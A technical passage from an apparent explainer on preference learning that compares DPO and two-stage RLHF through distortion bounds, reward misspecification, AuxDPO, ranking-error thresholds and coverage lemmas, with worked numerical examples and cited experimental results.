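Both examples can arise from people who are individually consistent but disagree with each other. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies how well a policy trained on the pooled choices of such people serves them on average. In the paper's model, each person has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for every response and follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing $y$ over $y'$ with probability $\sigma(b\,(u(y)-u(y')))$. The larger $b$ is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the trained policy's average utility.

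Suppose $b=5$. One response has a utility of 1 for 10% of people and 0 for the other 90%. Every alternative has a utility of 0.044 for that 90% and 0 for the 10%. The minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one balance, so every pair splits 50–50. The first response has an average utility of 0.10 and each alternative has 0.04, but the pooled choices don't distinguish them. The triangle-curl is zero, and the Bradley–Terry model fits the pooled data perfectly with equal scores for all responses, even though their average utilities differ.

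With only one comparison per person, no method can therefore guarantee a distortion below about 2.5 at $b=5$. Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted alternative beats in pairwise comparisons, achieves that figure. DPO and two-stage RLHF, which fits a reward model and then optimises the policy against it, are equivalent in this analysis. Their distortion is at most 6.4 if the policy can move any distance from the reference policy, but it can grow exponentially in $b$ if that distance is limited. The proof of the exponential result uses comparison data that often includes a response the reference policy almost never produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether such large distortion can occur when the data come from the reference policy.

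### A reward outside the policy's reach

Even if choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the policy may be unable to express the true reward. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show which implicit reward DPO then selects when data are unlimited. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of implicit rewards the policy can produce, $r^*$ the true reward, $p_{y,y'}(r)$ the share of people who prefer $y$ to $y'$ under reward $r$, and $n_{y,y'}$ the number of comparisons of that pair. DPO selects

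$$\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\ \sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{y,y'}(r^*)\,\|\,p_{y,y'}(r)\big)$$

This projects the true reward onto $\mathcal{R}$, weighting each pair by how often people compared it. If $\mathcal{R}$ contains the true reward, the weights don't matter. Otherwise, they determine which pairs the policy fits well and which it fits poorly.

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is the best. The policy has one parameter, $\theta$, and the responses' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Training starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has probability 1/3 and the expected reward is 2.

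Apart from a common constant, the implicit rewards are $t$, $-t$ and 0, with $t=\beta\theta$. The single number $t$ has to fit three pairs:

| Pair | True margin | Policy's margin | Value of $t$ that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | −1 | $2t$ | −0.5 |
| 1 over 3 | 1 | $t$ | 1 |
| 2 over 3 | 2 | $-t$ | −2 |

No value fits all three, so the result depends on the counts. Suppose the data contain ten comparisons of responses 1 and 3 for each comparison of the other two pairs. The true shares are σ(−1) = 0.269, σ(1) = 0.731 and σ(2) = 0.881. The derivative of the loss is zero when

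$$2\,[\sigma(2t)-0.269]+10\,[\sigma(t)-0.731]+[\sigma(t)-0.119]=0$$

where 0.119 is 1 − 0.881, the share who prefer response 3 to response 2. The solution is $t=0.40$. With $\beta=1$, the resulting policy compares with the starting policy and with training on equal counts as follows.

| | $\theta$ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
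| DPO, ten times as many 1–3 pairs | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.90 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.43 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.17 |

With the lopsided counts, DPO makes the best response the least likely, even though the labels are clean, the data are unlimited, the optimisation is exact and the reference policy covers every response with a probability of 1/3. If the audited losses of the three responses are 0.5, 0 and 1, the policy's audited loss rises from 0.50 to 0.55. Training still succeeds by the measures that DPO's consistency theorems address, since the pair error on the training distribution falls from 50% to 36%, the lowest value that any $\theta$ can reach.

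Changing $\beta$ doesn't help, because the solution $\theta=0.40/\beta$ is positive for every $\beta>0$, and every positive $\theta$ gives an expected reward below 2. At the common setting $\beta=0.1$, the best response's probability falls to 0.03%.

Equal counts don't always solve the problem. If training starts from a reference policy with $\theta=2$, which favours response 1, equal counts lower the expected reward from 1.90 to 1.87. Choosing counts that are sure not to lower the expected reward would require knowing the true reward.

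### AuxDPO

Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if the reward model is flexible enough. A reward model with a separate score for each response learns 2, 3 and 1, up to a constant, regardless of the counts. Reinforcement learning then picks the best $\theta$ for those rewards. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which is designed to reach the same policy without a separate reward model.

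AuxDPO adds an adjustable offset $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward in the DPO loss. Unrestricted offsets could explain all the preferences by themselves and leave the policy untrained. AuxDPO therefore restricts them to changes in reward that wouldn't alter the RLHF solution close to the reference policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0$$

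In the example, a small change in $\theta$ shifts probability between responses 1 and 2 and leaves response 3 almost unchanged, so the condition is $\delta(1)=\delta(2)$. The offsets then cancel from the margin between responses 1 and 2, so fitting that margin requires $t=-0.5$. Offsets of 1.5, 1.5 and 0 fit the other two pairs exactly. Because all three pairs now fit, their counts no longer affect the fit. With $\beta=1$, the policy gives the best response a probability of 0.51 and has an expected reward of 2.20.

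The guarantee covers only large values of $\beta$, which keep the policy close to the reference, so it does not support the approximation at DPO's usual $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=10$, AuxDPO's $\theta$ of −0.050 is close to the exact RLHF solution of −0.053. At $\beta=1$, AuxDPO stops at −0.5, while the exact solution is about −1.0, with an expected reward of 2.42.

Gopalan and colleagues tested AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten answer choices each. They trained Llama-3.1-8B either on UltraFeedback or on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro, then checked the answers it generated for held-out questions. DPOP is a variant of DPO that discourages lowering the preferred response's probability.

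| Training data | Untrained | DPO | IPO | DPOP | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4% | 27.1% | 31.7% | 32.6% | 39.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.4% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 52.0% |

These accuracies are more informative than a test on recorded pairs because they measure generated answers. Gopalan and colleagues give separate results for ten subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, DPO did worse than the untrained model in five of them, including law and history.

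Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback with DPO improved its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of how models rank pairs, by 14% over the untrained model, while training with AuxDPO improved it by 32%. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, DPO reduced accuracy by 8% and AuxDPO raised it by 18%. AuxDPO's gains don't establish that it works by correcting the projection, because nobody knows the true reward behind these datasets.

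### When two-stage RLHF does better than DPO

A separate reward model can also be too limited, although the three-response example suggests that it is safer. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the two methods with unlimited data and exact optimisation. They score each policy by its expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

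| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy class contains the optimal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy class does not | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

The one-parameter policy from the previous example also proves that RLHF can be strictly better than DPO. Let the rewards be 1, 1 and 0, with equal counts. Comparing responses 1 and 3 pushes $t$ up and comparing responses 2 and 3 pushes it down equally, so DPO stays at $t=0$ for every $\beta$. RLHF with a small $\beta$ moves nearly all the probability to response 1 or response 2, so it rarely produces response 3.

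If the reward model has this restriction instead and the policy can be any distribution, DPO finds the optimal policy. RLHF returns the reference policy, because the reward model learns equal scores for all three responses. If the reward model and the policy are both too limited but can express exactly the same rewards, the two methods produce the same policy.

Collecting new comparisons from the current policy, as online DPO does, doesn't necessarily close the gap. Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO ends up no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its updates follow the true objective.

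Shi and colleagues think that at equal size, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be too limited. A reward model only scores finished responses, but a policy generates one token at a time, so its probabilities must reflect the rewards of every possible continuation, weighted by their probability under the reference policy. This weighted combination can be complicated even when the true reward is simple. But in practice the reward model is sometimes much smaller than the policy. OpenAI's 2022 work on following instructions, for example, paired a reward model of 6 billion parameters with a policy of 175 billion.

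They tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using an existing harmlessness classifier as the true reward. When the first half of the policy's layers were frozen and the reward model was perfect, RLHF did better than online DPO. When the whole policy could be trained but only the last block and output layer of the reward model could, online DPO did better. Both results match the theory, though each comes from three training runs of a small model.

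### Whether large models are expressive enough

One could argue that a modern language model has enough parameters to make the projection error negligible. Mohri and Zhong's UltraFeedback data, for example, held at most 40,000 different responses, far fewer than their model's 8 billion parameters. Near the reference policy, a small change in the parameters changes a response's implicit reward by about $\beta$ times the dot product of that change with the gradient of the response's log-probability. If these gradients are linearly independent across the recorded responses, which is possible when parameters outnumber responses, a change in the parameters can produce any desired pattern of small rewards on those responses.

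This argument also raises a problem for AuxDPO. If the gradients are linearly independent, the condition on the offsets, as estimated from the recorded responses, is met only when every offset is zero, which would make AuxDPO the same as ordinary DPO. For large models, Gopalan and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty on each small batch and add a term that stops the offsets from shrinking to zero. AuxDPO's advantage at 8 billion parameters may therefore come partly from an effect that the theory doesn't describe, such as offsets that absorb noisy labels.

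But a policy can fit the recorded responses without being as expressive as the theory requires. There are vastly more possible prompts and responses than parameters, and a change that fits one pair also alters the probabilities of responses that nobody compared. The one-parameter policy could fit the 1–3 pair perfectly if that were the only pair in the data, but doing so would lower the probability of response 2.

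The available measurements only partly support the reply. Gopalan and colleagues varied the share of Transformer blocks they trained from 25% to 100%. Accuracy generally rose with that share but gained little beyond 75%, as one would expect if limited capacity were part of the problem. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when only the last block was trainable. But AuxDPO still led by 5 percentage points on MMLU-Pro when all 8 billion parameters were trainable, so either the projection error persists at that size or AuxDPO helps for another reason.

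Shi and colleagues' experiment comes closer to a direct test because its true reward is known, but it uses only GPT-2 Large and creates the limitation by freezing layers. They also cite larger studies, with models from the Llama and Tulu 2 families, in which RLHF did better than DPO when the reward signal was good. Those studies compare whole training methods, which also differ in whether the policy learns from its own responses. A developer could isolate the projection error in a large model by labeling enough pairs with a known reward to make sampling error negligible, then comparing DPO's policy with the best one that reinforcement learning finds for the same reward and network.

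## Why a low DPO loss can leave the model ranking the worse response higher

A policy with no pair error can still give a rejected response the higher probability, as Policy 1 does in the refund example. Wills and colleagues point out that DPO compares the two responses by their probability ratios to the reference policy, not by the probabilities themselves. A rejected response that starts out much more probable than the preferred one can therefore stay more probable after DPO has learned the pair.

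The reference policy in that example gives the unexplained refusal (response B) a probability of 0.10 and the forbidden refund (response C) a probability of 0.40. Policy 1 changes these to 0.11 and 0.29. With $\beta=1$, the margin is 0.417 and the loss on the pair falls from 0.693 to 0.506, but the refund is still more than twice as likely as the refusal.

### The loss at which a ranking flips

Theorem 4.1 of Chen and colleagues gives the exact loss a pair must reach before the policy ranks it correctly. Let $c$ be the reference policy's log-ratio in favour of the rejected response:

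$$c=\log\frac{p_l}{p_w}$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the probabilities that the reference policy gives to the preferred and the rejected response.

Rearranging the DPO margin separates $c$ from $a$, the trained policy's own log-ratio in favour of the preferred response:

$$m=\beta\,(a+c)$$

The policy ranks the pair correctly when $a\ge 0$, counting a tie as correct, which is equivalent to $m\ge\beta c$. Because the loss $-\log\sigma(m)$ falls as the margin $m$ rises, the ranking is correct exactly when the loss on the pair is at most $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. For responses B and C, $c=\log 4$ and the threshold is 0.223, well below Policy 1's loss of 0.506.

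The next table gives the thresholds for $\beta=0.1$.

| Reference log-ratio $c$ | Loss needed for a correct ranking | Domination constant for ranking error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 0.313 | 3.2 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 21 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 149 |

The last column comes from the domination argument. A wrongly ranked pair has a loss above its threshold, so dividing the loss by the threshold gives more than 1. If no pair in the data has a log-ratio above $c$, then

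$$E_{\text{rank}}\le\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\log(1+e^{-\beta c})}$$

The constant for pair error was 1/log 2, about 1.4, for every reference policy. For ranking error, the constant grows roughly like $e^{\beta c}$, so no single value works for every reference policy. Suppose $c$ is 50 on every pair and training raises the policy's log-ratio from −50 to −1. The DPO loss is then 0.0074 and the pair error is zero, but the ranking error is 100%.

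A smaller $\beta$ raises the loss threshold, which makes it look easier to reach, but the log-ratio must still rise by $c$ before the ranking flips. At $\beta=0.01$ and $c=50$, the threshold is 0.474 and the required rise is 50. The smaller $\beta$ does keep the pair's weight in the update higher as the log-ratio rises. When the ranking flips at $c=50$, that weight is 0.38 for $\beta=0.01$ and 0.007 for $\beta=0.1$.

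### When the best possible policy ranks a pair wrongly

More training doesn't always solve the problem, because DPO's exact optimum can also have the wrong order. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of people prefer $y_w$ and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. The margin with the lowest loss is then $\log(\alpha/(1-\alpha))$, and the policy that produces it satisfies

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}-c$$

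Chen and colleagues prove that the optimum of RLHF has the same ratio. This optimum ranks the pair correctly only if $\alpha$ is at least $\sigma(\beta c)$. With $\beta=0.1$, at least 73% of people must prefer the better response when $c=10$, 95% when $c=30$ and 99.3% when $c=50$. If 90% prefer it and $c=30$, perfect training leaves the rejected response about 3,000 times as probable as the preferred one. The excess DPO loss is zero at this optimum, so a calibration lemma that bounds ranking error by excess DPO loss also fails, even if the policy class contains every distribution.

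IPO, the variant of DPO with a squared loss, has a similar limitation. Its loss reaches zero when every pair's log-ratio has risen by the same fixed amount, which leaves any pair with a $c$ larger than that amount in the wrong order.

### Measurements on language models

In 2024, Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-trained open models they tested ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets. DPO had barely changed the models' accuracy. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, Zephyr-7B went from 46.2% to 46.5% and Tulu-2-7B from 46.7% to 46.1%. Response length accounts for part of the shortfall, since the two DPO models reached about 51% when ranked by average log-probability per token rather than total log-probability.

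They also compared four models with the optimum in the formula above on Alpaca Farm, a dataset in which four people judged each pair. Zephyr-7B after DPO ranked 42% of the pairs correctly, while the optimum would rank 99% correctly. Across the four models, with and without the length adjustment, accuracy was 19 to 59 percentage points below the optimum.

These ideals are probably too high. Chen and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the four votes and treated a unanimous vote as a preference of about 99.9%, which has log-odds of 6.9. But if 80% of people prefer a response, four voters will all choose it 41% of the time, and the true log-odds are only 1.4. Zephyr's lowest ideal, 90%, is also hard to explain. It should belong to the largest $\beta$ they tried, 10, where a unanimous vote moves the log-ratio by only 0.69. Zephyr ranked 41.5% of these pairs correctly before DPO, so reaching 90%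 would require nearly half of all pairs to start within 0.69 of a tie.

Their training experiments don't depend on the ideal. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF three times each and tracked 1,000 sampled training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the pairs that began in the wrong order had flipped to the right order when the validation loss reached its minimum. DPO had lowered the loss mostly by widening the margins of pairs that were already in the right order.

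The hardest pair listed has a $c$ of 457.6. In it, a user says they will check a VPN service's reviews, and the annotator preferred a long paragraph of further advice to the reply "You're welcome." At $\beta=0.1$, the loss on this pair would have to fall to about $10^{-20}$ before the ranking flipped. After training, the loss averaged 3.05, more than four times its untrained value, so DPO had strengthened the model's preference for "You're welcome."

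Pythia's win rate fell late in training while the test loss was still declining. To examine the reference policy's part in this, Chen and colleagues multiplied the reference term $c$ in the DPO loss by factors from 0 to 2 and trained a separate model for each. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together when the factor was 1.25 or more. With smaller factors, the policy's weights moved further from their starting point and the two measures could diverge. Chen and colleagues suspect that pushing the margin too far damages abilities the model acquired in pretraining.

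More recent measurements on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B found similar results. *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) tested models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the two responses. After DPO, the models ranked about 90% of pairs correctly when the preferred response also had the better style. Accuracy was 55% to 59% when the styles matched, and 13% to 19% when the preferred response had the worse style.

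The reference policy can explain only a small part of those last errors. SimPO, which has no reference policy, ranked only 18% to 24% of the same pairs correctly, still far below the 50% expected from random guessing. On UltraFeedback pairs like those in training, removing the reference policy made a larger difference for some models. For a Llama-3 model with only basic instruction training, accuracy was 65% with DPO and 78% with SimPO, but for the instruction-tuned Mistral it was 82% and 81%.

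### Whether DPO and RLHF are equivalent only under a condition

*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, draws a stronger conclusion from the same algebra. It argues that DPO's derivation silently assumes that the RLHF optimum ranks every recorded pair correctly. In the notation used here, the assumption is $c<\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the difference between the two responses' true rewards. Where it fails, the paper defines an "undesirable solution space", the set of policies for which

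$$-c<\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}<0$$

Such a policy has improved on the reference policy but still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, as Policy 1 does for responses B and C. According to Theorem 3.5, DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if the assumption holds for every pair.

The "only if" part is wrong under the conditions of DPO's derivation. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred response a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.9, with $\beta=1$ and a reward difference of 1, so 73% of people choose the preferred response. The assumption fails because $c$ is log 9, or 2.2. RLHF multiplies 0.1 by $e$ and rescales, which gives probabilities of 0.23 and 0.77. DPO's loss is lowest at a margin of 1, which gives the same probabilities, so both methods rank the rejected response higher.

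The proof starts from the RLHF optimum and relies on the DPO loss falling when the preferred response's log-ratio rises a little. The loss falls only if every label favours the preferred response. In the example, 27% of the labels favour the other response. Raising the margin from 1 to 1.5 lowers the loss on the majority's labels from 0.313 to 0.201 but raises the average loss over all labels from 0.582 to 0.605.

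With one-sided labels, the same step would also work for a reference policy that already ranks the pair correctly, so it would rule out equivalence there too and contradict the "if" part of the theorem. One-sided labels are a real problem, since most datasets have a single label per pair and DPO can keep increasing the margin. But a reward model fitted without limits to the same labels would also push the reward difference towards infinity, and RLHF would optimize for that reward.

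The paper concedes in one appendix that the substitution in DPO's derivation is valid whichever response the optimum favours, and in another that RLHF's optimum also favours the rejected response in these cases. The mistake is therefore to expect that the optimum DPO shares with RLHF must put the preferred response first. It can't when the reference policy is wrong by a large enough factor, because of the penalty for leaving that policy.

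The paper also describes DPO as getting trapped in the undesirable space because its updates weaken as the log-ratio approaches zero. With one-sided labels, the pair's weight never reaches zero, so progress toward the flip slows but doesn't stop. For $c=50$ and $\beta=0.1$, the weight falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.007 at the flip. A training run of ordinary length may well end before the flip, which fits the small number of flips in the Pythia experiment.

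The assumption often fails. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* reports that 45.5% of UltraFeedback pairs violate it for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. The reference log-ratios have a standard deviation of 46.69, while the rewards would shift them by only 0.20 on average. A shift of 0.20 corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02, which would mean people choose the preferred response only 50.5% of the time. The reward scores are therefore probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. If people instead split 75–25 on every pair, the shift would be 11, and more than a third of the pairs would still violate the assumption, assuming roughly normal log-ratios.

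### A constraint that favours the preferred response

The paper's remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a term to the RLHF objective that directly rewards a higher log-ratio for the preferred response. The resulting loss is DPO's with a target margin of

$$\gamma\left(\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the constraint. This can't literally apply to whole responses at the $\gamma=0.25$ of the experiments. For a response with a log-probability of −40, the reciprocal is about $2\times10^{17}$. The implementation presumably uses another scale, such as average probabilities per token.

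A second version, E-CPOC, requires a log-ratio of at least $\gamma$ on every pair. Its target margin is at least $\beta(\gamma+c)$, and subtracting that from the DPO margin cancels $c$. A wrongly ranked pair therefore has a loss of at least $\log(1+e^{\beta\gamma})$. This restores a domination bound on ranking error, with a constant that doesn't depend on the reference policy. But the policy must still move just as far to reverse a pair's ranking, and the paper has no experiments with this version.

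CPO's advantage on standard benchmarks was modest. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-adjusted win rate of 26.6% with CPO, compared with 25.1% with DPO and 25.9% with SimPO. The benchmark has 805 prompts, so differences of this size could be due to chance. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, CPO's win rate was 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO, but its confidence interval overlaps SimPO's.

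The difference was much larger when the experimenters deliberately used a bad reference policy. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the rejected responses from part of the data, then trained it with DPO or CPO on the remaining pairs. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Share of the data used to spoil the reference policy | Pairs violating the assumption | DPO | CPO |
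|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

These results support the advice to start DPO from a good model. RLHF with the same penalty would also keep the policy close to the spoiled reference, so the results don't show that DPO differs from RLHF.

Another comparison casts doubt on the paper's explanation for CPO's success. A baseline replaced every reference log-ratio that favoured the rejected response with zero, which removes exactly the problem described in the theory. Its length-adjusted win rate was 23.9%, while CPO reached 34.0% with the same judge. CPO's target margin must therefore also help in some other way. Tuning may explain part of the gap, because 34.0% was the best result among seven values of $\gamma$ on that benchmark.

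### How much a wrong ranking matters

Chen and colleagues don't treat ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. One reason to be cautious about using it that way is that a model can word the same good answer in many ways. Suppose an agent refuses forbidden refunds 90% of the time, with equal probability for each of a million wordings, and grants them 10% of the time in one fixed sentence. Each refusal has a probability of less than one in a million, so the agent ranks every refusal below the sentence granting the refund. Its ranking error is 100% even though its audited loss is 0.1.

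Experiments haven't settled whether DPO should give misranked pairs more or less weight. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the weight of pairs that the implicit reward orders wrongly. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 48.2% to 54.7%, while giving such pairs more weight made the model worse than ordinary DPO. Deng and colleagues did roughly the opposite by giving a larger target margin to pairs with a low score difference, measured by average log-probability per token. This raised a Llama-3-8B model's win rate from 18.2% to 26.4%.

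The two methods define a misranked pair differently and change other parts of the loss, so both results can be right. These differences also make it hard to attribute the improvements to better rankings alone. A policy can also correct a misranked pair just by making the rejected response less probable, and according to *Rethinking DPO* (2025), the part of the loss that does this can dominate training.

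Ranking error matters more when there are only a few possible outputs. Suppose the agent must produce either "grant" or "refuse", each a single token, and always picks the more probable one. On a forbidden request, its audited loss is 1 until the ranking flips and 0 afterwards. But short outputs usually have small log-ratios. If the reference policy grants the refund with probability 0.9, $c$ is 2.2, and at $\beta=0.1$ the ranking flips once the DPO loss on the pair falls below 0.589. The very large log-ratios in Chen and colleagues' hardest examples come mainly from comparing long answers with much shorter ones, where the ranking is a poor guide to which kind of answer the model will give.

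## From pairs in a dataset to the responses the model generates

Pair error and ranking error are measured on recorded responses, but a deployed model generates its own. A policy can order every recorded pair correctly and still give nearly all its probability to a response that no annotator has seen.

Take the refund request again, with the explained refusal (A), the unexplained refusal (B) and the forbidden refund (C). This time the reference policy gives each response a probability of 1/3. Annotators compare only A with B, and always prefer A. Suppose training with $\beta=0.1$ ends at the following policy.

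| Response | Reference policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, preferred | 1/3 | $10^{-10}$ |
| B, rejected | 1/3 | $10^{-70}$ |
| C, never compared | 1/3 | almost 1 |

The reference probabilities cancel from the margin, which is 0.1 × log($10^{60}$), or 13.8. The DPO loss is therefore $10^{-6}$, and the pair error and ranking error are both zero. But the agent grants almost every forbidden refund, so its audited loss is almost 1. If response C were flawless, the audited loss would be almost 0 and the DPO loss would still be $10^{-6}$, because the DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities of A and B and does not constrain the probability of C.

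### The missing lemma

A guarantee needs a lemma that uses an average over the data to bound the average over the policy's own responses. For one prompt, let $\mu(y)$ be the share of response $y$ in the data. Let $h(y)$ be a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the audited loss, whose average over the data is known to be $a$. The lemma must give an upper bound on the average of $h$ under the policy $\pi$. It has three standard versions, which differ in how they measure the distance between $\pi$ and $\mu$.

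The simplest uses the maximum density ratio, a constant $C$ such that $\pi(y)\le C\mu(y)$ for every response:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]=\sum_y\mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,h(y)\le C\,a$$

The second uses the chi-squared divergence, $\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_\mu[(\pi/\mu-1)^2]$, which averages the squared deviations of the ratio from 1. Since $\pi/\mu-1$ averages to zero over the data, subtracting $a$ from $h$ changes nothing, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

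$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]-a=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\mu}-1\Big)(h-a)\Big]\le\sqrt{\chi^2\,a(1-a)}$$

The last step uses the fact that a quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $a$ has a variance of at most $a(1-a)$.

The third uses total variation, the sum of $\pi(y)-\mu(y)$ over the responses that the policy has made more probable. Because $h$ is at most 1, its average can't rise by more than that sum, which Pinsker's inequality limits in turn:

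$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[h]-a\le\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\mu)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}$$

Suppose 1% of the recorded responses grant a forbidden refund. The policy triples the probability of each one and scales down the others, so its audited loss is 3%.

| Measure of distance | Value for this policy | Bound on audited loss | Value at which the bound reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum density ratio | 3 | 3% | 100 |
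| Chi-squared divergence | 0.04 | 3% | 99 |
| KL divergence | 0.013 | 9% | 1.96 |

The first two bounds are exact here. The KL bound is much looser: a divergence of only 0.02 adds 10 percentage points, whatever the loss on the data. A divergence of 10 would add 224 points, which makes the bound uninformative. A tighter inequality wouldn't help, because a policy that always gives one response whose probability in the data is 0.000045 also has a KL divergence of 10. That policy could have an audited loss of 1 even if the data contain almost no faults.

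Real models move much further than that. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) trained small Pythia models with DPO to write summaries of at most 53 tokens. The KL divergence from the reference policy was 44.9 for the model with 1.4 billion parameters and 69.0 for the one with 2.8 billion. The maximum density ratio is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, which is about $3\times10^{19}$ for the smaller model, and the chi-squared divergence is at least that number minus 1. All three bounds are therefore vacuous for these models, unless the loss on the data is almost exactly zero.

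It also matters whether distance is measured from the reference policy or from the data. In the refund example, the trained policy differs from the reference policy by only a factor of 3 and a KL divergence of 1.10. By the same measures, it is infinitely far from the data, because C never appears there. DPO's original recipe samples both responses from the reference policy, so C would have appeared in more than half of the pairs, but a developer who reuses an existing dataset can't rely on this.

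### When a small reward error still allows high regret

Preference data carry information about rewards, so for DPO the lemma has to transfer the accuracy of a learned reward from the dataset to the responses the model generates. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this step in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* for methods that fit a reward model and then find the best policy for it. They call a data distribution safe, for an error $\varepsilon$ and a regret limit $L$, if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ on the data leads to a regret below $L$. Error and regret are both expressed as fractions of their largest possible range.

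Their positive result is that if the data give every possible response some probability, a small enough $\varepsilon$ makes them safe. The error on any one response can't exceed $\varepsilon$ divided by that response's share of the data. For a single prompt, it is enough that

$$\varepsilon<\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_y\mu(y)$$

If the rarest response makes up one millionth of the data and the regret limit is 0.1, the reward error must be below 0.00000007. Fluri and colleagues prove that this condition is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

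If $\varepsilon$ is fixed before the data distribution is chosen, a distribution is unsafe whenever some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and its responses make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data, because a reward model can give those responses the top score and be right about everything else. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri illustrates this with harmful chatbot answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space. Such answers will be very rare in the training data, so a high score for them barely affects the average error. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, a hundred non-overlapping styles of harmful answer are enough to make every data distribution unsafe, because no distribution can give more than 1% to each of them.

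Two similar results hold for regularised training, which penalises distance from a reference policy. If the data cover everything and the reference policy isn't already optimal for the penalised objective, a small enough reward error guarantees that the trained policy has lower regret than the reference policy. But for any fixed error and penalty strength, the data are unsafe if the responses of some worst-case policy are rare enough in them. For RLHF with a KL penalty, the negative result requires that the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and that each prompt has a low-reward response whose probability is sufficiently small.

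The KL penalty doesn't prevent a small average reward error from producing a bad policy. Suppose $\beta=0.1$, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a response with a true reward of 0 has a reference probability of one in a million. Even if every other response has a reward of 1 and is scored correctly, scoring the bad response at 2.6 makes the optimal policy produce it about 90% of the time. This adds only 0.0000026 to the average reward error. A response half as probable would need a score only 0.07 higher to be produced as often, while its weight in the average would be halved. DPO has the same problem, because a DPO policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward.

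To check these conditions, a developer would need the true rewards of responses that nobody has sampled. The conditions also cover the worst case, so a distribution counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model is possible, however unlikely training is to produce it. Lukas Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than its worst case and leaves open how many observed failures, such as jailbreaks, have this cause.

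### Coverage results for DPO

Song and colleagues prove a guarantee for DPO under global coverage, meaning that a single constant $C$ bounds the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for every policy and response. They assume that the labelled responses come from the reference policy and that the implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on them. The shortfall of the DPO policy, in true reward minus the KL penalty, is then of order $C\sqrt\varepsilon$.

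The proof uses the first lemma above and the fact that the DPO policy is optimal for its own implicit reward. Because of this optimality, the shortfall is at most the average error in the reward difference between a response from the best policy and one from the DPO policy. This average is at most the square root of the mean squared error. Replacing both responses with samples from the reference policy introduces a factor of $C$ for each, which gives $C^2$ under the root and therefore $C$ outside it.

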